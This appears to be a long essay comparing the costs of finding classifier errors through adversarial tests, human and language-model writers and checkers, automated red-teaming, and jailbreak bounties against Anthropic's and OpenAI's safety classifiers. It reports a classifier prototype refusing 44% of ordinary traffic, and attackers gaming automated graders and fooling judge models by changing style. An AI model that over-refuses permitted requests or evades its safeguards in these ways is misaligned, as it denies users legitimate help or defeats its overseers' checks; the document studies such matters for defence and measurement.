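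Human writers seem to cause a milder version of the problem. Phang and colleagues also found that Adversarial NLI and a collection of adversarial questions were harder for all the models, and somewhat more so for the models the writers had attacked. Stronger models still tended to do better. The study included only two of the attacked models, too few to estimate the bias reliably.

Timed attacks avoid the unfairness. Bowman and Dahl suggest combining regular tests on ordinary examples with occasional contests that compare how hard each system is to fool. The injury study compared its classifiers this way, which required a separate round of attacks on each one.

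### The case for hard tests

A test set of difficult examples can be much smaller than an ordinary one. According to Bowman and Dahl, a few thousand examples are enough to detect an improvement in accuracy from 80% to 81%. Detecting an improvement from 98% to 98.1%, which removes the same proportion of errors, takes about a hundred times as many. They estimate that 500,000 examples with ten labels each would cost more than $1 million at $15 an hour. The three test sets in Adversarial NLI contain 3,200 examples in total, which cost about $6,200 at $1.95 each.

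Bowman and Dahl would like tests to be harder too. They object only to making them harder by selecting one model's errors.

Many of the sentences that workers wrote to fool BERT in the first round of Adversarial NLI exposed weaknesses that RoBERTa shared. RoBERTa had no part in that round, yet without training on any of the new examples it got 52% of the round's test wrong, compared with about 9% of MultiNLI. Adversarial NLI's longer passages must account for part of the difference.

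*Dynabench* argues that the higher price could be worth paying if adversarial tests last longer than ordinary ones. Models matched human scores on GLUE, a popular set of ordinary language tests, within about a year. GPT-3, released in 2020 and far larger than BERT, did barely better than guessing on Adversarial NLI when given only a few examples of the task.

An owner can reduce the bias by having writers attack several different models at once. *Dynabench* recommends this, along with keeping the tests from earlier rounds and adding ordinary examples, but concedes that nobody can include models that do not exist yet. For the advertisers, this means using one filter's confirmed misses to check whether its next version has fixed those faults, and using a random sample to choose between rival filters.

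### Humanity's Last Exam

Phan, Gatti and colleagues (2025) used the same kind of selection for *Humanity's Last Exam*, a recent and much more expensive test. They collected expert-level questions with short or multiple-choice answers and rejected any that leading language models could answer. Reviewers then examined the rest in two stages. The final exam has 2,500 public questions and a further private set. Examples include translating ancient Palmyrene script from a Roman tombstone and counting the paired tendons that a particular bone supports in a hummingbird (University of Sydney, 2026).

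Nearly 1,000 experts contributed to Humanity's Last Exam. The organisers offered $500,000 in prizes, with $5,000 for each of the 50 best questions and $500 for each of the next 500. That averages $200 for each of the 2,500 public questions, excluding reviewers' and organisers' time, which is about a hundred times the likely price of a confirmed error in Adversarial NLI. Most questions earned no prize, though contributors also became co-authors of the paper.

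Scores started very low because the organisers had removed the questions that models could answer, so the early scores don't measure how often models failed expert questions in general. *From LLM Reasoning to Autonomous AI Agents* (2025) reports that leading models of the time got less than 10% right and were often confident in their wrong answers. In July 2026, *Collaborative Disagreement Resolution for Scalable Oversight* (2026) put the accuracy of frontier models at roughly 20% to 40%. The newest models probably score higher.

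The selection also let in many wrong answers. FutureHouse, which builds AI tools for searching scientific literature, had one of its tools and a group of experts check 321 chemistry and biology questions. Ríos (2025) reports in *About accuracy in Humanity's Last Exam* that published research directly contradicted about 30% of the official answers and supported about 50%. The remaining 20% depended on interpretation. The exam's reviewers spent only a few minutes on each question and did not have to fully check its accuracy, according to The Decoder's *Nearly 29 percent of "Humanity's Last Exam" chemistry/biology answers are wrong*.

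Phan and colleagues later ran their own audit and found that experts disagreed on 15.4% of questions overall and about 18% in biology, chemistry and health. The 18% rises to 25% if one dissenting expert is enough to count a question as disputed. Much of the gap between the two audits may therefore come from how many experts had to object.

A question with a wrong official answer is more likely to pass the filter, because a model that answers it correctly is marked wrong. Suppose 5% of submitted questions have wrong official answers and models can answer 80% of the others. About a fifth of the questions that pass will then have wrong official answers. If models can answer 95% of the others, about half will.

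These errors also make the exam look harder to master than it is. If 15% of the official answers are wrong, a model that answers every question correctly will score only about 85%, so the exam may seem to stay difficult for longer partly because of its errors. The model will also look overconfident, because some correct answers it gives with high confidence will be marked wrong. *HLE-Verified* (2026) provides a corrected version of the exam and measures how much the faulty questions distorted accuracy and confidence scores. It sets aside the questions still in dispute for specialists to resolve.

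## Comparisons of people and language models as writers and checkers

A contributor to Humanity's Last Exam could earn up to $5,000 for one question. A language model can write an example for a cent or two and label one for less, so a classifier's owner may wonder what paid people still add. Redwood used GPT-3 to paraphrase its contractors' snippets, and later studies compared people and models directly as writers, attackers and checkers of other people's labels.

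### People and GPT-3.5 on the same task

In *Illuminating Blind Spots of Language Models with Targeted Agent-in-the-Loop Synthetic Data*, Lippmann, Spaan and Yang gave the same work to 168 online workers and to GPT-3.5, an OpenAI model far weaker than current ones. They wanted to repair two smaller classifiers, BERT and Llama 2 7B. Each classifier did three tasks: judging whether a film review was positive, whether two sentences meant the same thing, and whether a sentence contained the answer to a question.

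The team collected errors that the classifiers made with a confidence of at least 0.65. To get more of them, it ran two programs that make small changes to a text without changing its true label. People or GPT-3.5 then did three things:

1. Explain why the classifier might have got a text wrong, in terms that could apply to similar texts.
2. Suggest a different weakness that could also cause errors.
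3. Write and label a new example that fits one of these explanations.

The new examples enlarged each training set by 2%. For the baseline, the team added the same number of known errors with corrected labels instead, much as Han and colleagues had done. The team then retrained the classifiers and counted their confident errors on test texts that the two programs had altered.

Nobody saw how the classifier labelled the new examples, so this was standard writing aimed at a suspected blind spot. The workers earned $12 an hour and cost $1,072 in total. GPT-3.5 produced the same number of explanations and examples for $46. The three training sets grew by 2,668 examples. If both classifiers used the same examples for each task, each example cost about 40 cents from people and 1.7 cents from GPT-3.5.

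The table averages the cut in confident errors over the two classifiers and the two programs.

| Task | Old errors with corrected labels | New examples from people | New examples from GPT-3.5 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Same meaning | 6% | 44% | 28% |
| Film reviews | 8% | 19% | 24% |
| Question and answer | 10% | 3% | 19% |
| All 12 results, weighted equally | 8% | 22% | 23% |

The last row does not match the paper's text, which gives average cuts of 15.78% for people and 22.37% for GPT-3.5. Those figures make the model clearly better, but plain averages of the published results are nearly tied, at 21.7% for people and 23.4% for GPT-3.5.

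The difference seems to come from how the results were averaged. Pooling each classifier's errors across all the tasks, calculating the percentage reduction, and then averaging the two classifiers gives 15.9% and 22.2%, very close to the published figures. Pooling gives more weight to tasks with more errors. The question-and-answer task, where people did worst, accounted for 45% of the original errors, while the same-meaning task, where they did best, accounted for 18%.

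A classifier's owner usually has one task, so the separate rows are more useful than either average. On the same-meaning task, people's lead over GPT-3.5 came mostly from BERT, where people's examples cut errors by 35% and GPT-3.5's cut them by 8%. For Llama 2, the reductions were 52% and 47%. On the question-and-answer task, people's examples helped less than correcting old errors did, and in one of the four results they increased confident errors by 5.5%.

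Lippmann and colleagues found that several workers had not understood that task. Automatic filters removed very short, repeated or nonsensical entries, but a sincere answer with the wrong label could pass. People therefore did worse partly because of poor training and checking, which an owner could fix at some cost. People also supplied some of the best ideas. One worker noticed that changing "June 15" to "John 15" had turned a date into a Bible reference, which GPT-3.5 missed.

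For the same money, an owner could have bought 23 times as many examples from GPT-3.5. The study does not show whether the extra examples would have helped or repeated the earlier ones. The team gave the model no sample answers because these tended to make its writing too uniform. The gains were measured on automatically altered text. Accuracy on unaltered text changed by at most one percentage point, so the gains may not carry over to ordinary errors.

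### Writers who get suggestions from a model

An owner can also have a model draft an example and pay a person to improve it. Bartolo, Thrush and colleagues (2021) tested this in *Models in the Loop*, using questions about short Wikipedia passages. They randomly assigned Mechanical Turk workers to 20 versions of the task and collected 2,000 valid questions in each. Three other workers checked every question. The target model was a version of ELECTRA already trained on earlier adversarial questions, so people rarely fooled it.

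In the assisted versions, a writer could ask for a suggested question, then use it, edit it or ask for another. Some versions first offered the questions that ELECTRA had got most wrong, and some suggested an answer as well. The table adds the cost of the writing time at $15 an hour.

| What the writer had | Median time per question | Confirmed fooling rate | Writing time per confirmed error | Cost per confirmed error |
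|---|---|---|---|---|
| No model | 57 seconds | 0.6% | 3 h 12 min | $48 |
| ELECTRA's verdict | 62 seconds | 1.9% | 1 h 21 min | $20 |
| No verdict, but suggestions that ELECTRA got wrong | 56 seconds | 4.0% | 29 min | $7 |
| The verdict and such suggestions | 64 seconds | 6.3% | 21 min | $5 |
| The verdict, such suggestions and a suggested answer | 44 seconds | 9.5% | 11 min | $3 |

The top two rows give the comparison that the injury study and *Beat the Machine* lacked. Writers who saw the verdict took 8% longer per question and fooled ELECTRA three times as often, so adversarial writing was well worth its extra cost for finding errors. The two rates rest on only about 13 and 37 errors, so the true ratio could be anywhere from about 1.6 to 5.6. The writers who saw the verdict also earned a bonus for each confirmed error, and the study can't separate the effect of the bonus from that of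 the feedback.

Suggestions made a larger difference than the verdict. Writers who had suggestions but no verdict or bonus found errors almost three times as fast as unassisted adversarial writers, because a program had already tried many questions on ELECTRA and kept the ones ELECTRA got wrong. Such a program can test thousands of drafts at almost no cost. But many of those drafts were faulty, so a person still had to turn them into valid questions and other people had to confirm the answers.

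Among the assisted versions that showed writers the verdict, the fastest took 38.5 seconds per question, 37% less than unassisted adversarial writing. This version suggested answers as well as questions, but did not select the questions for difficulty. Even with suggested answers, writers asked for an average of 0.91 suggestions per question, so they did not depend on the assistant entirely.

A high fooling rate did not guarantee good training data. Bartolo and colleagues trained a new ELECTRA model on each set of 2,000 questions and tested it on collections from other projects. The model trained on unassisted adversarial questions reached an F1 of 58.8, and the one trained on standard questions reached 52.0. None of the assisted sets beat 58.8, and the sets with fooling rates above 9% scored about 55. Some assisted sets did better on the hardest adversarial test, where the best raised F1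 from 26.9 to 30.7.

Bartolo and colleagues found that training on adversarial questions gave better results on outside tests than training on standard questions, but Kaushik and colleagues found the reverse. Both projects used ELECTRA and tested training sets that included failed attempts. Bartolo and colleagues point out that their own training sets were small and that adversarial data help more when data are scarce. Kaushik and colleagues trained on more than five times as many questions. But the two studies also attacked models of different strength, so the contradiction remains unexplained.

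### Models that imitate human attacks

A language model can also learn from people's past attacks and produce many more like them. *Improving Question Answering Model Robustness with Synthetic Adversarial Data Generation* (2021) describes a generator trained on 10,000 ordinary questions and 30,000 that people had written to fool earlier models. Six question-answering models then answered each generated question. If at least five gave the intended answer, the program kept that answer. If at least two agreed on a different answer, the program used that one instead. If no two agreed, it discarded the question. This produced 314,811 synthetic questions.

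In a randomised trial, workers wrote questions intended to make RoBERTa models give wrong answers, without knowing how each model had been trained. They earned 20 cents per question and another 50 cents for each confirmed error.

| Training data | Fooling rate | Workers' pay per confirmed error |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary human questions | 20.7% | about $1.47 |
| The same, plus human adversarial questions | 17.6% | about $1.64 |
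| The same, plus synthetic questions | 8.8% | about $2.77 |
| The same, plus 1.5 million more synthetic questions | 12.3% | about $2.13 |

The rate at which new attackers fooled each model is stronger evidence than a score on an old test, because the attackers could adapt to the model. Training on the human adversarial questions alone made RoBERTa only slightly harder to fool, but adding the synthetic ones halved the fooling rate. However, the model trained on the largest synthetic set was easier to fool than the one trained on the smaller set.

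The synthetic questions worked best alongside human ones. In an early experiment without filtering, a model trained only on synthetic questions scored 21 points lower on one adversarial test than a model trained on human-written data. Filtering the questions and using more of them cut the gap to about seven points. The question generator was itself trained on thousands of attacks that people were paid to write.

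Sinha, Balashankar and colleagues (*Break it, Imitate it, Fix it*, 2023) tested whether the human attacks were necessary. They chose a generator no more capable than the classifier it was meant to improve, so that any gain would come from the examples and not from a stronger model's knowledge. They trained the generator on the first round of Adversarial NLI, then tested the retrained BERT classifier on the second and third rounds, which were not in its training data.

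Training on the human attacks alone gave an accuracy of 32.5% on the second round and 29.4% on the third. The better of two imitation methods raised accuracy to 43.4% and 39.9%. Programs that altered the human examples without learning how people attack lowered second-round accuracy to between 28% and 30%. The imitation generators also did much worse when trained on ordinary examples instead of attacks.

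When the generator had fewer than 500 human examples, the gains did not carry over to both later rounds. With about 1,000, the simpler imitation method achieved roughly 60% of the improvement it got from all 16,900. The classifier had already trained on the full set in every case, so this result doesn't show that an owner could have bought only 1,000.

The same approach helped less with the hate speech data from the Vidgen project. It raised AUC by 0.02 on each of the two later rounds, which is about the size of the uncertainty. Sinha and colleagues did not ask people to attack the improved classifiers. They also report that accuracy on ordinary sentence pairs fell.

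They were also surprised to find that the share of correct labels did not reliably predict which generator's examples would improve the classifier. Only 39% of a sample from the simpler imitation method had the right label, compared with 51% for a word-substitution program that made the classifier worse. A classifier's owner may be able to tolerate such errors in examples bought for training, but not in a list of confirmed misses.

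### Machine-written tests

Test questions need to be correct and hard enough to reveal errors. In *What Has Been Lost with Synthetic Evaluation?*, Gill, Ravichander and Marasović (2025) asked GPT-4-Turbo to recreate two sets of human-written reading questions, one about negation and the other, DROP, about quantities. GPT-4-Turbo produced few valid questions when given the instructions originally written for crowdworkers. After the researchers had revised the prompt many times, one of them judged 73% of the negation questions and 89% of the quantity questions valid.

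Sixteen language researchers then compared the human and machine versions without knowing which was which, and often preferred the machine's because it followed the guidelines more closely. But the machine-written questions were easier. Five language models averaged 81% accuracy on the valid machine-written negation questions and 74% on the human ones. On questions about quantities, their average F1 was 82 for the machine-written ones and 61 for the human ones.

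The larger gap may partly reflect adversarial writing. The people who wrote questions for DROP had to write ones that an older model got wrong, while GPT-4-Turbo had no such requirement. The negation questions were written without this rule, so their smaller gap is better evidence of a difference between human and machine writing. The ranking of the five models also changed with who wrote the negation questions. GPT-4o came last on the human-written ones and first on the machine-written ones, so an owner who used the cheap machine-written test to choose a model could have picked the wrong one.

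Human checking also used up much of the saving. Gill and colleagues paid $1,744 for 1,242 answers to find out which questions had a clear solution. At three answers per question, checking added about $4.20 to the cost of each question, however little it cost to generate. Newer models should write better questions than GPT-4-Turbo did, but outside checks will still be needed as long as the test is supposed to contain questions that models get wrong.

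### People and automated attackers on the same targets

Red-teaming means attacking a system to find its faults before someone else does. *The Automation Advantage in AI Red Teaming* (Mulla, Dawson and colleagues, 2025) compared manual and automated attempts at 30 challenges on a public website. In each challenge, users tried to get past the defences of a system built on a language model. The website confirmed successes automatically, so nobody had to judge them.

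Users solved 69.5% of the challenges they attempted with some automation and 47.6% of those they attempted by hand. The automated group included people who mixed the two approaches, who succeeded less often (63.1%) than those who relied on automation alone (76.9%). Successful manual attempts took a median of 1.5 minutes, compared with 11.6 for automated ones. The paper calls this 5.2 times faster, but the medians differ by a factor of nearly eight.

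These figures come from users who chose their own methods, not from a controlled trial. Users had little reason to automate a challenge they could solve in a minute. Somebody who made one half-hearted attempt and left counted as a manual failure, while anybody who wrote a program was probably skilled and determined. The researchers also had to guess from the pattern of requests which sessions were automated.

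A session's chance of success also depends on the number of attempts, which averaged 472.5 in automated sessions and 8 in manual ones. If every attempt had an independent 1% chance of success, a manual session would succeed 8% of the time and an automated one 99%, although neither method was better per attempt. *Comparison requires valid measurement* (2026) argues more generally that red-teaming success rates are comparable only if they estimate the same quantity. A useful quantity for a classifier's owner would be distinct confirmed misses per dollar, which Mulla and colleagues did not measure.

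Computer security offers a rough idea of how the costs compare. *Comparing AI Agents to Cybersecurity Professionals in Real-World Penetration Testing* (2025) had AI agents and professionals look for weaknesses in the same network. One version of the agent cost $18.21 an hour and another cost $59, and the two versions found similar numbers of weaknesses. The average American professional in this field earns about $60 an hour. The agent reported more false positives than the people did, so checking its reports would use up some of the saving.

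The agent and the professionals also each found faults that the other missed. The agent overlooked a serious fault in a system that people could easily examine through its graphical interface. It also found a fault that none of the professionals had, on an old server whose page modern browsers refused to open. If people and programs search this differently, an owner who pays for both will find a wider range of errors. But this was one network, and a text classifier has no buttons or browser pages to cause such a difference.

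Automated attackers also depend on people for instructions about what to look for. *On the Framing Effect of AI Red-Teaming Instructions* (2026) compared the instructions in manual and automated exercises and found that they affect what the exercise finds. A program instructed to look for attacks on religious groups may produce thousands of examples without trying an obscure kind of hate speech, and a human searcher might miss it too.

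In interviews for *Organization Matters* (2025), 11 of 15 red-teamers had high hopes for automated tools but did not rely on those available. Besides cost, an argument for using such tools is that the work can harm people, as *Effective Automation to Support the Human Infrastructure in AI Red Teaming* (2025) points out. This is a serious concern when the job is to write or read hate speech all day. The paper nevertheless argues that automation should support skilled people, because judging risks in context requires their expertise.

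### Language models as checkers

The price of a label has fallen even further than the price of an example. In *Decision Models vs. LLMs as Rubric Judges*, Rao and Callison-Burch (2026) had several models make 5,003 judgements about essays, chatbot replies and other texts, and compared the results with human ratings. Three inexpensive language models cost between about $1.80 and $20 each for the whole set, or 0.04 to 0.4 cents per judgement. At Lin and colleagues' price, human judgements would have cost $150. Jev, a classifier-like model that returns only probabilities for the permitted answers, cost 6 cents.

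Cheap labels are useful for finding a classifier's errors only if the checker makes different errors. Rao and Callison-Burch found that on the judgements where Jev was most confidently wrong, the language models gave the same wrong answer 96.0% of the time, compared with an expected 50.3% if their errors had been independent. For a second classifier-like model, Perplexity's Decider, the figures were 86.5% and 47.9%. More expensive language models also repeated the errors.

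Such overlap could eliminate the saving for the advertisers. In the opening example, people have to label 20,000 random pages, at a cost of $600, to find one miss. The cheapest of these language models could label them for about $7. But if it repeated 96% of the filter's misses, it would reveal only one in 25, and the owner would need 500,000 labels per miss, costing about $180. If it also wrongly flagged 1% of harmless pages, the owner would have to check about 4,750 false finds for each real one. Three human judgements on each, at 3 cents apiece, would add about $430. The total would be roughly the $600 that people charge for the whole job, and any pages missed by both the filter and the language model would stay hidden.

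That calculation illustrates a risk but can't be used as a forecast, because the 96% comes from a different kind of task. Most of the judgements were ratings on a scale, and models tended to give lower ratings than people did. Some of the shared errors may therefore reflect conventions that nobody had explained to the models. The errors might overlap less when the task is deciding whether a page is hateful, or more if the checker and the filter learned from similar data.

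Sending only the filter's doubtful cases to a language model does not solve the problem either. In Rao and Callison-Burch's simulation, this saved money but added at most 2.7 percentage points to the accuracy of the best single model, even with the confidence threshold set using the correct answers. The first model's confident errors never reached the second model, which would have repeated most of them anyway.

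Using a checker from another company may help, but probably only to a degree. *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (2025) found that models shared more errors when they had the same developer or underlying design. Accurate models also shared more errors, so a better checker may make fewer errors overall but have a larger share of them in common with the model it checks.

Checking deliberate attacks is harder than checking ordinary text. *A Coin Flip for Safety* (2026) compared language models' verdicts with 6,442 human-verified labels for responses in adversarial tests. On average, the models were only slightly more accurate than chance, and they substantially overestimated how often attacks succeeded. A classifier's owner who paid bonuses based on such verdicts would often pay for attacks that had failed.

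Checkers can also miss harmful responses. Eiras, Zemour and colleagues (2025) found in *Know Thy Judge* that changing only the style of a response could raise a checker's miss rate on harmful responses by up to 24 percentage points. Deliberate attacks made some checkers pass every harmful response. A writer who fools the filter with an unusual style may therefore fool the checker with the same text, and the owner will then record a real miss as a failed attempt. A checker can make this error even if it agrees closely with people on ordinary examples, so the owner needs human labels for a sample of the adversarial texts, including attempts that the checker judged to have failed.

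Language models are more useful for finding suspicious labels in existing data. *Are LLMs Better than Reported?* (2024) describes using a group of models to relabel a dataset and flag items where they confidently disagree with the original label. The more confident the disagreement, the more likely the original label was to be wrong. Experts can then review the flagged items instead of the whole dataset. An owner with 2,000 disagreements between a classifier and a single labeller could use this method to decide which to send to people first.

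## Evidence from classifiers in use

Apart from AdSafe's web-page filter, most of the classifiers described so far existed only for research. Some companies that run classifiers on live traffic have also published how they look for misses. They rarely report what a miss cost them, but they worked with real inputs, often including genuine attempts to get past the filter.

### Google's advertising filter

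*Detecting Adversarial Advertisements in the Wild* (Sculley, Otey and colleagues, 2011) describes how Google blocked ads for counterfeit goods, phishing sites, malware and similar abuses. Automated models allowed or blocked an ad when they were confident, and trained experts reviewed some of the rest. Google had tried cheaper crowd workers in a pilot, but their labels were not good enough.

The experts had to settle hard cases, supply training examples, notice new tricks, review the ads that most people saw, and measure how much the system missed. Each job calls for different ads. Google had been drawing separate samples, and replaced them with a single one:

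1. Separate the ads by language, then into new ads, recently blocked ads and all others.
2. Divide each group into bands by the models' combined score, and decide how many ads to review from each band. Ads with high scores that are still running are likely misses, and ads with middling scores are useful for training. A few ads come from every band, including those the models consider safe.
3. Within a band, give each ad a priority equal to the number of times Google has displayed it, divided by a random number between 0 and 1. Review the ads with the highest priorities.

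The last step favours widely seen ads but still allows unbiased estimates. Suppose the highest priority among the ads left out is 2,000. An ad with 100 displays had a 5% chance of entering the sample, so it counts as 2,000 displays if it was chosen. An ad with 50,000 displays was certain to enter and counts as 50,000.

The combined sample increased the experts' effective impact by 50%. It also produced unbiased measurements about ten times sooner, at no extra cost. Sculley and colleagues don't convert "impact" into ads caught per hour, so readers can't calculate a price per miss from the gain.

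Google's experts also did guided search, using a tool that combined keywords with filters for other features of an ad. The team had concluded independently of Attenberg and Provost that experts needed such a tool. Once the experts had noticed a new kind of bad ad, a few dozen labels chosen by uncertainty sampling were often enough to train a working model. Experts could also write a blocking rule by hand and have it running within minutes. These rules accounted for less than 4% of the system's impact, so their main value was speed. There is no count of the bad ads found by searching.

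### OpenAI's moderation classifier

Markov, Zhang and colleagues relied much more on active learning in *A Holistic Approach to Undesired Content Detection in the Real World* (2022). Their classifier was built to detect sexual, hateful, violent, self-harm and harassing text in the traffic of OpenAI's language models. They labelled a mixture of random texts, texts the current classifier scored above a threshold, and texts it scored near 0.5.

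To test this mixture, the team started with 6,000 public examples and ran three rounds. In each round, the classifier scored 500,000 texts from real traffic and the team labelled about 2,000 of them. In a parallel run, the team chose the 2,000 at random. The table adds the labelling cost per positive, calculated at Lin and colleagues' price of 3 cents.

| Category | Share of random texts | Share with active learning | Cost per positive, random | Cost per positive, active learning |
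|---|---|---|---|---|
| Any unwanted text | 3.4% | about 40% | 88 cents | 8 cents |
| Hateful | 0.17% | 3.09% | $18 | 97 cents |
| Self-harm | 0.09% | 1.85% | $33 | $1.60 |
| Hateful threats | 0.03% | 0.67% | $100 | $4.50 |

Across the eight categories, OpenAI's active learning found 10 to 22 times as many positives as random sampling. Attenberg and Provost had seen uncertainty sampling fail on very rare categories, but their classifier sometimes had no positives to learn from. OpenAI started with public examples and also picked texts with high classifier scores.

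At 15 cents each, search or writing would still have been cheaper for the three rare categories. But real traffic was much better training data than text made for the purpose. The team tested classifiers trained on three datasets against a sample of real traffic, scoring them by the area under the precision-recall curve, which is 1 for a perfect classifier. With about 90,000 public examples, the score for hateful text was 0.417. Adding 69,000 synthetic examples, many built from templates, raised it to 0.551, and adding 60,000 labelled texts from real traffic raised it to 0.843. For self-harm, the three scores were 0.063, 0.086 and 0.621.

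This is some of the best evidence for ordinary labelling, although the comparison is not entirely fair. The real texts were added last, on top of everything else, and templates are a poor substitute for 69,000 human-written examples.

The table also counts positives rather than misses. A text that the classifier confidently passes can enter the training set only through the random part of the mixture, and even 2,000 random texts contain an average of 0.6 hateful threats. Active learning therefore added almost none of the classifier's confident errors on the rarest categories to the training set.

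OpenAI's staff looked for other weaknesses by attacking each new version before its release. Markov and colleagues list two faults found this way, both false alarms. The classifier gave high hate scores to text containing a "#", probably because many hateful training examples were tweets. It also gave high hate scores to harmless sentences, such as one about hating black cats. The team corrected these faults with synthetic examples and a different mix of training data. They considered the attacks effective at finding unknown failures, but too dependent on staff time to repeat at scale.

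The team also audited its labels. For each category, auditors checked ten texts that annotators had labelled as positive and ten to which the classifier gave a probability above 50%. A random sample would have consisted almost entirely of harmless texts, on which nearly everyone agrees. In a separate check, the team trained one model on each half of the data and used it to look for suspicious labels in the other half. If an audit of a sample found that more than 30% of these suspicious labels were wrong, annotators relabelled all the suspicious texts.

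### Bounties on the classifiers that guard AI models

Developers of language models also use classifiers to stop people from getting help with, for example, chemical or biological weapons. A jailbreak is a prompting method that gets past a model's safeguards, and a universal jailbreak works on nearly all the dangerous questions in a field. Several developers pay outsiders for universal jailbreaks, which are much harder to find than a single input the classifier misses.

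The most detailed records come from Anthropic, which develops the Claude models. *Constitutional Classifiers* (Sharma, Tong and colleagues, 2025) describes classifiers that check what users ask and what the model answers. Anthropic invited 405 people to attack a prototype, and about 183 took an active part. They had to get detailed answers to ten forbidden questions, and an answer counted if it had at least half the detail that a model without safeguards would give.

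None of the 113 reports succeeded on all ten questions, and 28 did not qualify for the analysis. A fault in the software around the classifiers had made one report seem to contain a universal jailbreak. Nine reports answered more than six questions. Sharma and colleagues believe many high-scoring answers were less useful than their scores implied, because participants had learned how to get high scores from the automated grader.

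Anthropic's *Constitutional Classifiers* (2025) describes a week-long public demonstration in February 2025 with eight questions about chemical weapons. Nobody passed all eight in the first five days. Four participants did in the last two days, one with a universal jailbreak and another with a borderline case of one.

In the third programme in the table, participants attacked a later version, which *Constitutional Classifiers++* (Cunningham, Wei and colleagues, 2026) calls production-grade. A finding against that version counts as serious if the attack got answers to more than five of eight questions.

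| | Prototype | Public demonstration | Production-grade version |
|---|---|---|---|
| People | 183 active | 339 | Not published |
| Estimated hours | 4,720 | 3,700 | 1,736 |
| Largest reward offered | $15,000 | $20,000 | $35,000 |
| Total paid | $95,000 | $55,000 | Not published |
| Universal jailbreaks | 0 | 1 | 0 |
| Serious findings | 9 | 4 | 1 |
| Hours per serious finding | 524 | 925 | 1,736 |
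| Payment per serious finding | $10,600 | $13,750 | Unknown |

The hours per finding rise from left to right in the table, but the definition of a serious finding also changes, so the table doesn't measure progress. The hours are also rough estimates. For the prototype, Anthropic counted every fixed-length block of time in which a participant sent at least one query, and set the length of the block using 69 participants' reports of their own hours. The 90% interval is 3,242 to 7,417 hours, and participants may have exaggerated.

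Finding no universal jailbreaks in 4,720 hours is still some evidence that they are hard to find. If finding one took 1,500 hours on average, a programme of this length would find none only about 4% of the time. That calculation assumes every hour is equally likely to succeed, but a few skilled people probably account for most of the chance of success.

### What the payments leave out

The payments average about $20 an hour for the prototype and $15 for the demonstration, but almost nobody earned those rates. In the demonstration, four winners shared the $55,000 and everyone else earned nothing. At the illustrative specialist rate of $60 an hour, 3,700 hours would cost $222,000, or $55,500 per serious finding. A bounty is cheap for the owner partly because people who fail do most of the work unpaid.

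Anthropic's published totals also leave out its own staff and the people who checked reports at HackerOne, the company that ran the programme. The automated grader that judged answers in the demonstration made some errors, and running it again would have changed the outcome for 0.26% of submissions.

It matters even more that the attacked version resembles the one in use. The prototype refused about 44% of ordinary traffic on Claude.ai, which no company could accept in a real product, so its record is weak evidence about a classifier that people would tolerate. An improved version increased refusals by only 0.38 percentage points, but the 183 participants never attacked it. Anthropic instead tested that version on 10,000 machine-written attacks, which succeeded 86% of the time without classifiers and 4.4% of the time with them. In the public demonstration that followed, attackers found a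 universal jailbreak within a week.

The demonstration favoured the attackers in two ways. They could see immediately from the grader whether an answer was detailed enough, which a real attacker could learn only by following the instructions. Anthropic also left the classifiers unchanged for the whole week. In real use, it could investigate users who repeatedly triggered the classifiers and fix weaknesses once it found them.

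The participants may also have made the task look harder than it is. Anthropic selected the prototype's attackers partly for their ethics, and Sharma and colleagues acknowledge that these attackers represent only some of the people who might attack a real system. Participants could also collect a reward as soon as an answer reached half the full detail, so they had little reason to look for anything worse.

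### Four versions under attack

Cunningham and colleagues compared four designs by the number of queries per serious finding, because the amount of effort varied so much.

| Design | Queries by attackers | Serious findings | Queries per finding | Real traffic refused |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Separate classifiers for requests and answers | 695,000 | 13 | 53,000 | 0.073% |
| One classifier that reads both together | 226,000 | 2 | 113,000 | 0.038% |
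| A cheap classifier, then a better one | 569,000 | 5 | 114,000 | 0.036% |
| Production-grade version | 198,000 | 1 | 198,000 | 0.050% |

The production-grade version has the best record, with one finding in 198,000 queries, but a single finding is very weak evidence. At the oldest design's rate, that many queries would have produced about 3.7 findings. If the two designs were equally strong, there would still be about a 15% chance of seeing one finding or none, allowing for chance variation in both counts.

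Anthropic also changed the rules between campaigns. For the last two designs, it replaced four of the eight questions, gave participants sample questions with the grading criteria, raised the top reward and paid less for attacks that worked on only a few questions. The classifiers guarded different Claude models as well. The injury study avoided such problems by assigning attackers at random.

The time a successful attacker spends can understate the total effort behind a finding. The one serious finding against the production-grade version took the person who found it 30 hours, but all the attackers together spent 1,736 hours. An owner who pays attackers by the hour has to budget for the total, though the 30 hours is more relevant to how quickly a capable attacker could get through.

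Bounty participants can also miss weaknesses that other people find. No participant found a universal jailbreak for the two-stage design in the third row, but experts outside the programme did, although they needed substantial effort and automated tools.

The refusal rates in the table include any dangerous requests that the classifiers rightly stopped, so they are upper limits on the share of traffic refused by mistake. Anthropic's *Next-generation Constitutional Classifiers* describes the 0.05% rate as an 87% drop, which is correct relative to the 0.38% reported in 2025. But the 0.38% was an increase over a model without classifiers, equivalent to about 19 of 5,000 sampled conversations, and was not statistically significant. The final design refused about a third less often than the oldest design in the table, but more often than both intermediate designs.

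Despite these weaknesses, the records are good evidence that persistent attackers find failures that routine sampling would probably miss. Against the oldest design, attackers needed 53,000 queries for each serious finding. Each finding included at least six successful answers, so roughly one attacking query in 9,000 produced such an answer. If attackers sent 1% of ordinary traffic, someone reading random conversations would have to read about 900,000 to see one, and would need the expertise to recognise it.

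### What other developers have disclosed

OpenAI has published the terms of its bounties but much less about their results. *Bio bug bounty*, for ChatGPT agent, offered $25,000 for the first universal jailbreak that got the agent to answer ten biological and chemical questions, and $10,000 to the first team to do so with several jailbreaks. *GPT-5 Bio Bug Bounty Program* (2025) offered the same prizes. *GPT-5.5 Bio Bounty Program* (2026) kept the $25,000 prize but required answers to only five questions and covered a single product.

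In July 2026, OpenAI (2026) turned this into a continuing private programme and doubled the reward to $50,000. Participants must sign a non-disclosure agreement. OpenAI didn't say in the announcement whether anyone had won the earlier prize, how many people had tried or how long they had spent. It may have raised the reward because jailbreaks had become harder to find, or because it wanted more people to look.

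OpenAI also reports using more than 700,000 GPU hours of automated red-teaming to search for universal jailbreaks in GPT-5.6, alongside work by staff and outside experts. At an illustrative $1 per GPU hour, the computing alone would cost as much as 14 of the new top rewards. When people report a jailbreak, OpenAI reproduces it, works on a fix and tests again.

Penligent, a security tools vendor, relays from OpenAI's documentation that the UK AI Security Institute, a government body, still found universal jailbreaks for cyberattack tasks in every round of testing before the launch, some within hours. OpenAI fixed the specific attacks, but the institute expected further testing to uncover similar ones.

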